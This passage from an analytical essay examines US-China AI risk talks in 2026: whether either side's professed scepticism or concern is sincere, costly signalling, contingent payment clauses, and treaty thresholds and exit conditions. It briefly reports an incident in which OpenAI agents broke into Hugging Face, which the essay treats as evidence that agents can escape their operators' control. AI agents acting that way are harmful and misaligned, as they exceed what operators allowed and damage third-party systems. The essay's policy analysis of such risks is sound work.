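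There is little sign that trade concessions were a reward for talking about AI. The tariff cuts apply in both directions, and neither government described any trade term that way. The incident channel fits the idea of a sceptical government being rewarded for taking part even less well. Stan reports that American officials proposed it at talks before the summit, as an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. A government seeking concessions for taking part would have done better to wait for China to ask.

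Even a sceptic might want the channel because it requires so little. In the example of two states that would each lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, suppose each gives up 0.1 units for an alert channel that removes one hundredth of the risk. A state that puts the risk at 3% expects the channel to save it 0.3 units, and one that puts it at 8% expects to save 0.8. Both gain without compensation from the other, so neither can credibly threaten to stay out.

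If the White House is right, China accepted Trump's name for the technology, but apparently only in the American version. China's foreign ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

China also failed to win relief from American export controls on chips, which it has long opposed. The US Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Although China was publicly the side more worried about AI risk, it made no concessions in exchange for American cooperation and received none for its own.

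The Biden administration, which expressed much more concern about AI risk, obtained a similar commitment. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment Bessent described in Shenzhen is broader, since it covers all major military action, but China has not confirmed it. The comparison suggests that professing a higher risk did not prevent a deal of this kind. It can't show whether professing a low risk helped, because it is a single comparison across two years in which the technology changed a great deal.

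The earlier summits don't provide a test either. The United States could not block the Paris statement the way Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol, and other governments issued it without American support.

No government has yet had to accept a burdensome joint limit on AI, so states have not had to negotiate over how to share the burden. If sincerely doubting AI risk gives a government a bargaining advantage, that advantage should appear when states argue over which of them will idle their data centres. The record up to late 2026 can't show whether it would appear.

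### Whether incidents changed what officials said

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two governments had already agreed in May to talk, so the break-in can't explain that decision. It may have influenced the September decision to create an incident channel, but other events could have too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes growing public concern before the summit. That month, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

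Company leaders changed their behaviour more visibly than governments did. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council the day before Xi arrived at the White House.

Trump's public position barely moved that month. He told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and before meeting Xi he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took the post to mean that he still opposed guardrails. His November remark about minimum guardrails was a small shift, but he made it four months after the break-in and shortly after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Either event, or something else, could have prompted it.

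Statements like these are also too coarse to reveal a change in a leader's estimate. In the two-state example, an official who moved from 3% to 6% would become willing to carry 60 units of the limit's cost instead of 30, but could still say that global regulation is a mistake. None of the leaders has published a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether their beliefs changed while their speeches stayed the same.

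Incidents can even strengthen the case against limits on AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Someone worried about AI in general might have seen the same attacks as a reason to limit it.

### Which premises the disagreement turns on

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues helps explain why one break-in would not settle much. Most of the underlying conflicts about existential risk concerned cause and effect (40%) or forecasts (26%), and only 11% concerned values.

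Ten speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that nobody has a credible route to superintelligence in the near term. Another optimistic argument was that AI has no reason to acquire the drives that would make it hostile, because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. The first optimistic argument has weakened more than the second, because the podcasts ran from 2018 to March 2026 and progress since the early ones has made a long wait for very capable systems harder to assume.

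LeCun's case doesn't depend on a long wait. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as capable as the systems that try to manipulate them, and these assistants would block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Someone who accepts this can see the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary failure that will lead to better defences. By the end of September, Nvidia had released software for preventing AI security incidents. Yampolskiy would reply that such a record is weak evidence about a failure that allows no second attempt. The break-in is evidence that agents can escape their operators' control, but it doesn't settle the two men's disagreement over whether a far more capable system could be stopped afterwards.

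Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can settle disputed forecasts over time and that research can narrow disputes about causes. But an earlier project they cite brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion, and the experts' views hardly converged. If specialists with time and goodwill could not persuade one another, delegates with instructions probably won't either. That would limit the persuasion effect in both directions, and gives some support to the idea that an honest sceptic's view would last through a negotiation. However, Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests argued, and officials may have other reasons for their positions.

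### Other reasons to play down the risk

American officials seldom argue about any of these premises in public. In Paris, Vance objected to the cost of regulation. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, which is a reasonable worry whatever the risk from AI. Kratsios objected to who would be in charge. After the September summit, he supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". A person could accept both men's arguments and still think a catastrophe quite likely.

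Fear of losing a lead explains more of what Trump and Bessent have said than a low estimate of risk does. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In negotiations, this fear can look exactly like scepticism about the risk. Suppose a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% and so values the limit at 80 units, but expects to lose a technological lead worth 50. It will then accept only 30 units of the shared burden, the same as a state that puts the chance at 3% and has no lead to lose. The difference would show if inspectors could prove that China had stopped too, though no one has offered such proof. It should ease the first state's fear, but it would not persuade the second that the danger was serious enough to justify a larger burden.

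People who think the risk is high feel the same competitive pressure. Amodei warned that Chinese firms might pull ahead even as he announced his company's slowdown. Competition can therefore lead a worried person and a sceptic to the same policy, as it does in models of AI races.

Domestic politics probably also matters. Kratsios's complaint about a "globalist scheme of control" would appeal to American voters who distrust international bodies, and several leading AI executives attended the state dinner for Xi. But the industry was not united against caution that month, since two of its most prominent leaders had just slowed their own work. If Trump were mainly following voters, growing public concern should eventually push him towards firmer rules. His remarks in Shenzhen were mixed, so they are little help in testing this.

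The evidence that scepticism is a tactic to extract concessions is weaker, because the United States asked for the incident channel and got nothing visible in return. Scepticism could still be a tactic for avoiding limits, much as Saudi envoys benefit from delay in the climate talks. The undefined dialogue that now exists would suit a government with that aim, but it would also suit one that honestly saw little danger.

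Chinese commentators were suspicious of American concern about AI risk rather than American doubt about it. Asia Times reports that they attributed Washington's interest in talks to a fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If many Chinese officials share that view, American claims that the risk is high or low are unlikely to change their own estimates.

China's professed concern deserves the same scrutiny, because Xi's calls for human control, even if sincere, were also convenient. A joint limit would probably hold back the leading country more, and Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It would have support there, having formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

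### What leaders say in private

An outsider could separate these explanations only by knowing what the leaders tell their own advisers. Outsiders might learn this from intelligence assessments, negotiating instructions or candid interviews like those Henry and Sundstrom conducted about Russia and Kyoto. They can't learn it from the published statements and readouts, so whether private estimates match public ones is still unknown.

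Governments' actions offer only hints about what they believe. The American request for an alert channel suggests that somebody in the government is worried about serious AI incidents, but the channel would be worth having even if officials thought the risk was very low. Tight chip controls show that Washington thinks advanced AI is powerful, but not whether it thinks AI is hard to control, because a government would want to keep a decisive weapon from a rival in either case.

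The clearest difference within the American government is between Bessent, who talks publicly about shared risks and testing before release, and Trump, who talks about winning. They may disagree, or they may be dividing the work between them. In Schelling's terms, Bessent resembles an agent whose directors have restricted what he can concede, and he could tell his Chinese counterparts that the president would never accept more. Trump's scepticism would then help the United States commit to its position, even if everyone else in the delegation was worried about AI risk. Public accounts of the talks do not show Bessent using this argument, and he has had little need to, because only a dialogue and an alert channel have been under negotiation.

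## How a counterpart should respond

In the worked example, State A sincerely put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, State B put it at 10%, and B conceded 4 units in return for a joint limit. Before conceding anything, B's delegates can infer from A's belief that A will refuse any limit that comes with less than 2 units of compensation. Whether the belief is also evidence about AI depends on how A came to hold it.

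### What B can learn from A's belief

Suppose unbiased officials with A's evidence would reach a low estimate 80% of the time if AI is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. On learning that A's officials are sceptical, B should halve the odds it gives to danger, which lowers its estimate from 10% to about 5%. The two estimates then total less than 8%, so there is no deal.

Now suppose there is an even chance that A's officials would have been sceptical whatever the evidence, because their careers depend on AI. The chance of a low estimate is then 90% if AI is safe and 70% if it is dangerous, so B should lower its probability that AI is dangerous only to about 8%. If the officials were certain to be sceptical, B should not change its probability at all. B therefore needs only a rough idea of how likely A's officials would be to hold the same view if AI were dangerous, and doesn't have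 to settle whether they are deceiving themselves.

By the same reasoning, a counterpart should give more weight to opinions that go against the holder's interests. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the model. The company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so this was an awkward time to slow down. But Amodei also called for mandatory testing of commercial models, which would slow competitors too, so his worry is not wholly against his interests.

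B should also separate A's evidence from A's conclusion. A self-deceived official may cite a sound safety test, and B can ask for the data without giving any weight to the official's opinion of what the data show.

### Judging sincerity from conduct

A's statements can't show what it privately believes, but an action can if a bluffer would lose too much by taking it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) develops this idea, which is called costly signalling.

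B can use A's precautions to infer rough limits on A's real estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, A could spend 3 units on a safety programme that halved the chance of a second disaster, which would do 100 units of damage. The programme is worthwhile only if A puts that chance above 6%. If A tells B that both dangers are around 2% but quietly funds the programme, B has reason to suspect that A is feigning scepticism. B learns less if A declines the programme, because a state feigning scepticism might decline it too. If A privately put the chance at 10%, it would expect to lose 2 units by declining, but could gain 4 in the talks by looking careless. B should therefore give more weight to precautions A tries to hide than to open neglect.

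B's analysts might look at whether A keeps offline backups of its power-grid controls, how quickly it could shut down a data centre, and what its armed forces demand of their own AI systems. Many of these precautions have other uses. Offline backups, for example, also protect against human hackers. Political disputes can also make the evidence harder to interpret. When the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in 2026, the decision may not have reflected alarm about what the models could do. According to Fortune (2026), the Department of War was feuding with the company over military use of its models, and by June had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere.

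A party can prove that it is worried about AI risk more easily than it can prove that it isn't. The costly signals for AI that CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed in 2023 include building test facilities and accepting continuing checks on the chips in data centres, both of which suggest caution. A sceptical party can best support a low risk estimate by accepting liability for the harm it considers unlikely.

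Insurance is probably a poor measure of this. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million. But insurers are retreating largely because they lack data on losses and can't see how customers use AI, so their retreat doesn't show that they think the danger is great. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies have legal reasons to list remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

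A government's own guarantees would be more informative about how much risk it sees. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. A government that put the chance of such losses at 2% would expect a guarantee to cost a fifth of what a government that put it at 10% would expect. If A refuses to promise other countries any compensation, B should ask why, though the reason may be that treasuries dislike all open-ended promises.

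Evidence from conduct also goes out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that theories of signalling usually assume a state's intentions stay fixed, whereas officials change their minds and lose office. B should therefore repeat its assessment after an election in A or a large advance in AI.

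### How far to trust personal impressions

Leaders often believe they can judge people's sincerity by meeting them. Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, found that leaders treat these impressions as evidence, alongside actions that require sacrifice. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", but Germany invaded Czechoslovakia six months later.

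Ronald Reagan's impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev helped to change his view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988. American intelligence agencies, which judged those intentions mainly by Soviet military capabilities, took about a year longer. Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study these and other judgements in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, but did not try to establish whether the leaders were right. A few famous meetings are also too small a sample to show how often leaders' impressions are accurate.

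In the laboratory studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, people were only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy across 18 samples, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More confident judges were also more inclined to think that a message was true. These studies have the weaknesses that von Hippel and Trivers pointed out, but they give B no reason to offer more just because its president came home convinced.

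People can also interpret the same action differently, even when it involves real sacrifice or risk. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Germany would not respect its treaties, while Chamberlain still thought its aims were limited. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, kept his hostile view of Soviet aims despite substantial concessions by Gorbachev. B's delegates can guard against this by writing down, before the talks, which actions by A would change their minds. They can also give the same file to two analysts who start with opposite suspicions.

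### A clause that pays out if an incident occurs

A contingent clause takes effect only if a defined event occurs, so two sides can bet on a disagreement instead of settling it. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months. A doubtful customer can propose a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for delay. A builder who meant the promise should be happy to accept.

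In AI talks, A could promise to give B *X* units if a defined incident occurs, and B could pay A 0.06*X* for the promise whether or not the incident occurs. If A puts the chance of the incident at 2%, it expects to hand over 0.02*X* and so to gain 0.04*X* overall. If B puts the chance at 10%, it expects to receive 0.10*X* and so also to gain 0.04*X*. But if A is feigning scepticism and privately puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose 0.04*X*.

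That loss exposes the bluff only if it is larger than what A gains by bluffing. If B makes its 4-unit concession only if A signs the clause, then A, when feigning scepticism, will still sign as long as the loss, 0.04*X*, is less than 4. To expose the bluff, *X* must exceed 100, the amount A would lose in the catastrophe itself.

Smaller exaggerations require even larger stakes. The table shows what A gains by claiming 2% when its private estimate is higher, assuming B still pays half the difference between the two states' expected losses.

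| A's private estimate | Extra concession from claiming 2% | Expected result of the clause for A | *X* needed to expose the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | loses 0.04*X* | more than 100 |
| 8% | 3 | loses 0.02*X* | more than 150 |
| 7% | 2.5 | loses 0.01*X* | more than 250 |
| 6% | 2 | breaks even | no amount is enough |

At a lower price, a smaller bet would be enough to deter a feigned sceptic. If B paid only 0.03*X*, a feigned sceptic whose real estimate is 10% would expect to lose 0.07*X*, so *X* would only have to exceed about 57. However, a sincere sceptic would expect to gain just 0.01*X*, and a cautious government might turn down a large bet for so little.

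B could instead pay the whole concession through the clause. With *X* at 100, B would pay 6 units for A's promise and make no other payment. A sincere sceptic would expect to give back 2 and keep 4, the same as before. A feigned sceptic would expect to lose 4 and would do better to admit to an estimate of 10%. By its own estimate, B would expect to receive 10 units for its 6, whereas it would get nothing back from a plain payment. If the chance is really 2%, B still loses 4 on average, as it would with a plain payment.

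The terms A proposes can also reveal how confident it is. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* discusses a company that offered an artist a royalty on each set of designs sold, and interprets the offer as a sign that the company feared poor sales, even though it needed to seem confident to the artist. B could look for a similar sign by asking A to draft the clause. If A says an incident is very unlikely but will promise only a token sum, it may be less sure than it claims.

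A refusal is weaker evidence of what a government believes than an acceptance, because a government can sincerely put the chance at 2% and still be unwilling to explain to its parliament why it might owe a rival 100 units. The clause also doesn't distinguish an honest sceptic from a self-deceived one, since both expect to profit from it. Raising the stakes may not make a self-deceived official reconsider, because a larger prize for accuracy did not make the debaters' factual beliefs any less one-sided. But if the official is wrong, the clause at least compensates B.

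B also has to consider why A is so willing to bet. The Program on Negotiation warns that the other party may have information you lack. If A has run tests that B hasn't seen and eagerly accepts a large *X*, B should lower its estimate somewhat before agreeing on a price.

Negotiators don't always think of contingent clauses. In two experiments, Kray, Lind and Thompson (*It's a Bet!*, 2005) found that people were less likely to include one when their concern for the relationship and their accountability to others were out of balance. Delegates who fear their critics at home but hardly know their counterparts might be in that position.

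### Choosing an event that can trigger payment

The catastrophe can't trigger the clause, because there might be nobody left to pay or collect, and because the limit is supposed to prevent it. The trigger has to be an earlier event that could still happen under the limit, such as a deployed AI agent taking over computers that its operator doesn't control. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) writes that states limiting the development of new systems would probably leave the use of existing ones unrestricted, so such incidents would remain possible.

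But A and B may disagree less about the incident than about the catastrophe. A sceptic who reasons like LeCun might expect many incidents but believe that defences will improve after each one. That sceptic would sincerely refuse to bet against an incident, and B would be wrong to call the refusal a bluff. Both sides should therefore estimate how likely the proposed trigger is before they set a price.

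A also has a reason to hide incidents. If A were feigning scepticism, put the chance of an incident at 10% and could conceal half of them, it would expect to pay only 5% of the time. It would still receive 0.06*X*, so it would gain from signing and the test would fail. The trigger should therefore be something B or a third country can observe directly. The American and Chinese incident channel could carry reports, but the two governments would first have to define an incident. At home, A could set up a database like the one CSIS recommends for the United States, modelled on the confidential reporting system for aviation.

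The definition has to be narrow. One tracker that Finke cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a clause that covered them all would pay out almost immediately. He also warns that anyone who wants limits to stay in place could cause an incident on purpose. B would have a motive to do so if it stood to collect *X*. The two states could send the money to an international safety fund instead, but B would then have less reason to pay for the promise.

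A trigger can also come too late. In 1937 Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it broke its 1935 naval agreement. Germany annexed Austria the following year, and Henderson was still vouching for Hitler's word days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Likewise, if a clause took effect only after an AI system had killed thousands of people, a run of escapes and near misses could occur without triggering it.

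### Thresholds and exit conditions in proposed treaties

Researchers have proposed using the same idea more broadly, in treaties that adjust restrictions as evidence arrives. Karnofsky (2024) describes if-then commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance on the protections it must have if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the audits showed an unacceptable risk.

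A sceptic might accept a threshold more readily than an outright ban because it would expect its models to pass, and the worried side might accept one because it expects some to fail. They would still have to agree on where to set it. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation starts at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

The two sides need to agree whose position prevails if the tests are inconclusive. Some researchers want developers to prove that a model is safe, while others assume that governments will have to prove it dangerous. A sceptic gains a great deal from the second rule, because inconclusive tests are common. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

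Exit conditions matter as much as entry conditions. Finke looked at eight treaties or treaty systems on weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Many let a state leave over "extraordinary events", but leaving this way can start a new dispute. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and many states still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

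For AI, Finke recommends a limit that lasts five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax it. If the members can't agree on conditions by then, they can extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to react if an outsider started building.

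An exit condition can reduce what B has to concede. Suppose each state loses 4 units if the limit runs its full course, but only 2 if a safety test allows the states to lift it early. A puts the chance of passing the test at 90%, and B puts it at 30%. A now expects to lose 2.2 units, and because it values the protection at 2, it needs only 0.2 in compensation instead of 2. If the states split the gain equally, B's concession falls from 4 to 3.4. This assumes the test is reliable. If it wrongly passed dangerous systems, B would have made concessions for protection that ended too soon.

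Finke's plan has a weakness when one side is a sincere sceptic. If both sides must agree to an extension, the sceptic can demand another concession after five years. B could ask for the limit to continue until the test is passed, but A would fear that B would never accept any result. An outside panel could instead decide whether the test has been passed, with members both states had approved before seeing the results.

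### Testing with experts the sceptic trusts

A test can change A's estimate only if A trusts the people who run it. Druckman and McGrath give the example of a climate sceptic who distrusts the scientists providing the evidence. More evidence from those scientists would not persuade the sceptic, but evidence from another source might. Joint programmes can be slow, though. Britain's electricity board helped pay for a joint programme on acid rain, but separate British work produced useful evidence sooner.

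The experts should choose a test whose result would be hard to explain away. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's proposal to work backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers. A quiz can show that a model knows biology without showing that it could help a beginner make a weapon. A randomised trial comparing beginners who had access to the model with beginners who didn't would be more persuasive, though the organisers would need a safe substitute for the weapon.

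Before the test, each side should say how each possible result would change its estimate of the risk. This can reveal motivated reasoning that the contingent clause can't. A rational person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose A puts the risk at 2%, thinks its model has an 80% chance of passing, and says a pass would lower its estimate to 1%. A failure must then raise the estimate to 6% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%). If A says a failure would change nothing, it is treating only good news as evidence.

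If A accepted the 6% and its model failed, B's concession would fall from 4 units to 2, or to 3 if the failure also raised B's own estimate to 12%. But if the model passed, B should lower its estimate, and the two states might no longer want a limit. Testing can also spread dangerous knowledge, and it gives a sceptic who wants no limit a respectable reason to delay. It is best suited to cases where the sceptic is honest and experts can answer the question within months. The earlier project that brought opposing AI experts together for months hardly changed their forecasts, so B shouldn't expect discussion alone to settle the disagreement.

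### Paying, refusing or binding oneself in turn

Conceding is often the best response to a sincere sceptic who can block an agreement. In the worked example, B still gains 2 units after conceding 4, and gets nothing if it refuses. But B should make the concession as A complies, rather than when the agreement is signed. Russia won its larger forest allowance three years before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and gained a second concession in the meantime.

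Paying A may also encourage other states to profess scepticism. B loses 2 units by refusing, so refusal makes sense only if it saves B more than that later. It would save 3 units if three other states would each win an extra unit by copying A, but if only one would, B should pay. This calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to countries outside the talks, which is a further reason not to refuse lightly.

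In some games, a counterpart who refuses to give way can make stubbornness unprofitable while losing little. In Heller and Winter's market, the stubborn firm gains only because its realistic rival cuts its output. If the rival kept producing 1/3, the stubborn firm would earn 1/12, less than the 1/9 it would earn as a realist. The rival's earnings would fall only from 1/16 to 1/18. A rival that expected to meet many such firms might accept that loss. AI talks differ because there will be few of them and each failure exposes everyone to the danger.

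Refusal cannot deter a sincere sceptic, who did not choose the belief for its rewards, but it could deter those who feign scepticism and governments that appoint sceptics for tactical reasons. McManus found that leaders with a strong reputation for madness met forceful resistance more often, but did not test whether the resistance made later leaders behave more reasonably. Refusal therefore fits best when B has good evidence of a bluff, expects many similar talks and is able to wait.

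B can also commit itself, as Schelling's negotiators do. If its parliament forbade it to concede more than 2.5 units, A would still accept, because it needs only 2. B would save 1.5 compared with an equal split. This works against a sincere belief because the belief sets only the minimum A will accept, not the 4 units it hopes to get. But B has to know A's estimate accurately. If A actually put the risk at 1%, it would need 3 units, and B's law would prevent a deal.

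A law would bind B more firmly than a leader's promise would. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. B's voters might similarly forgive a leader who conceded more than promised to prevent a catastrophe, and A would know this. Binding oneself suits a worried side that knows the sceptic's limit well and has an institution that can block further concessions. If A has already bound itself, B's doing the same would remove flexibility that the two sides may need to reach a deal.

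### Going around the negotiator

None of this is necessary if the sceptical envoy doesn't speak for the people who will decide. In Russia, Putin made the decision on the Kyoto Protocol, so a concession designed to satisfy his sceptical adviser Illarionov would have been wasted.

Governments that look united often contain people with different estimates. By the autumn of 1938, Chamberlain's foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was much more suspicious of Hitler than Chamberlain was. In Reagan's second term, Secretary of State George Shultz trusted Gorbachev more than the intelligence agencies did, and clashed repeatedly with the director of central intelligence. B can look for similar divisions in A, perhaps between the ministry that promotes AI and the one that would respond to an accident. B could then send its test results to the second ministry or propose talks between the two countries' scientists.

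A might see this as interference, and officials who agree with B could lose influence if their colleagues saw them as B's friends. The envoy may also become harder to deal with. A private approach through scientists or a trusted go-between, such as the American environmental group in the Kyoto talks, carries less risk than a public appeal.

Going around the envoy makes sense in cases of strategic delegation, where a government has sent a sceptic whose view it does not share. It is little use if the president is the sceptic, or if the rest of the government shares the envoy's belief. B should check other ministries' budgets and precautions before deciding which case it faces.

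### Checking the worried side's own estimate

B's estimate of 10% may be motivated too. B's AI researchers may depend on public concern for their funding, and its industry may be behind A's and so have more to gain from a joint limit. Its delegates have probably argued the case for months, and even 15 minutes of preparation moved the debaters towards their assigned side. B should therefore take its estimate from people who aren't negotiating and whose budgets don't depend on the answer, and record it before the talks begin.

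The contingent clause tests B as well as A. If B really puts the chance of the incident at 10%, A's promise to pay 100 units if it happens is worth 10 to B, and 6 is a good price. A finance minister who objects to paying even 3 may have a lower estimate than the one in B's speeches, or may be unwilling to gamble or doubt that A would pay. B can also apply the rule about test results to itself. If its officials say that a failed test would raise their estimate to 15% but a pass would only show that the model had hidden its abilities, they are treating only bad news as evidence.

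B's delegates should also list the weaknesses in their own case, because doing so made impasse much rarer in the mock lawsuit. The list might include the years in which predicted disasters did not happen, or the steps between a break-in by AI agents and the loss of human control. The reviewers should be free to raise the estimate as well as lower it, because B would also find it comforting to believe the danger is small.

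The answer changes how much B should concede. If B's estimate is 10%, it can concede up to 6 units and still benefit from the limit. If the review lowers the estimate to 7%, B should concede no more than 3 units, and an equal split of the net gain would give A 2.5. Below 6%, B would gain too little from the limit to cover the 2 units that A needs.
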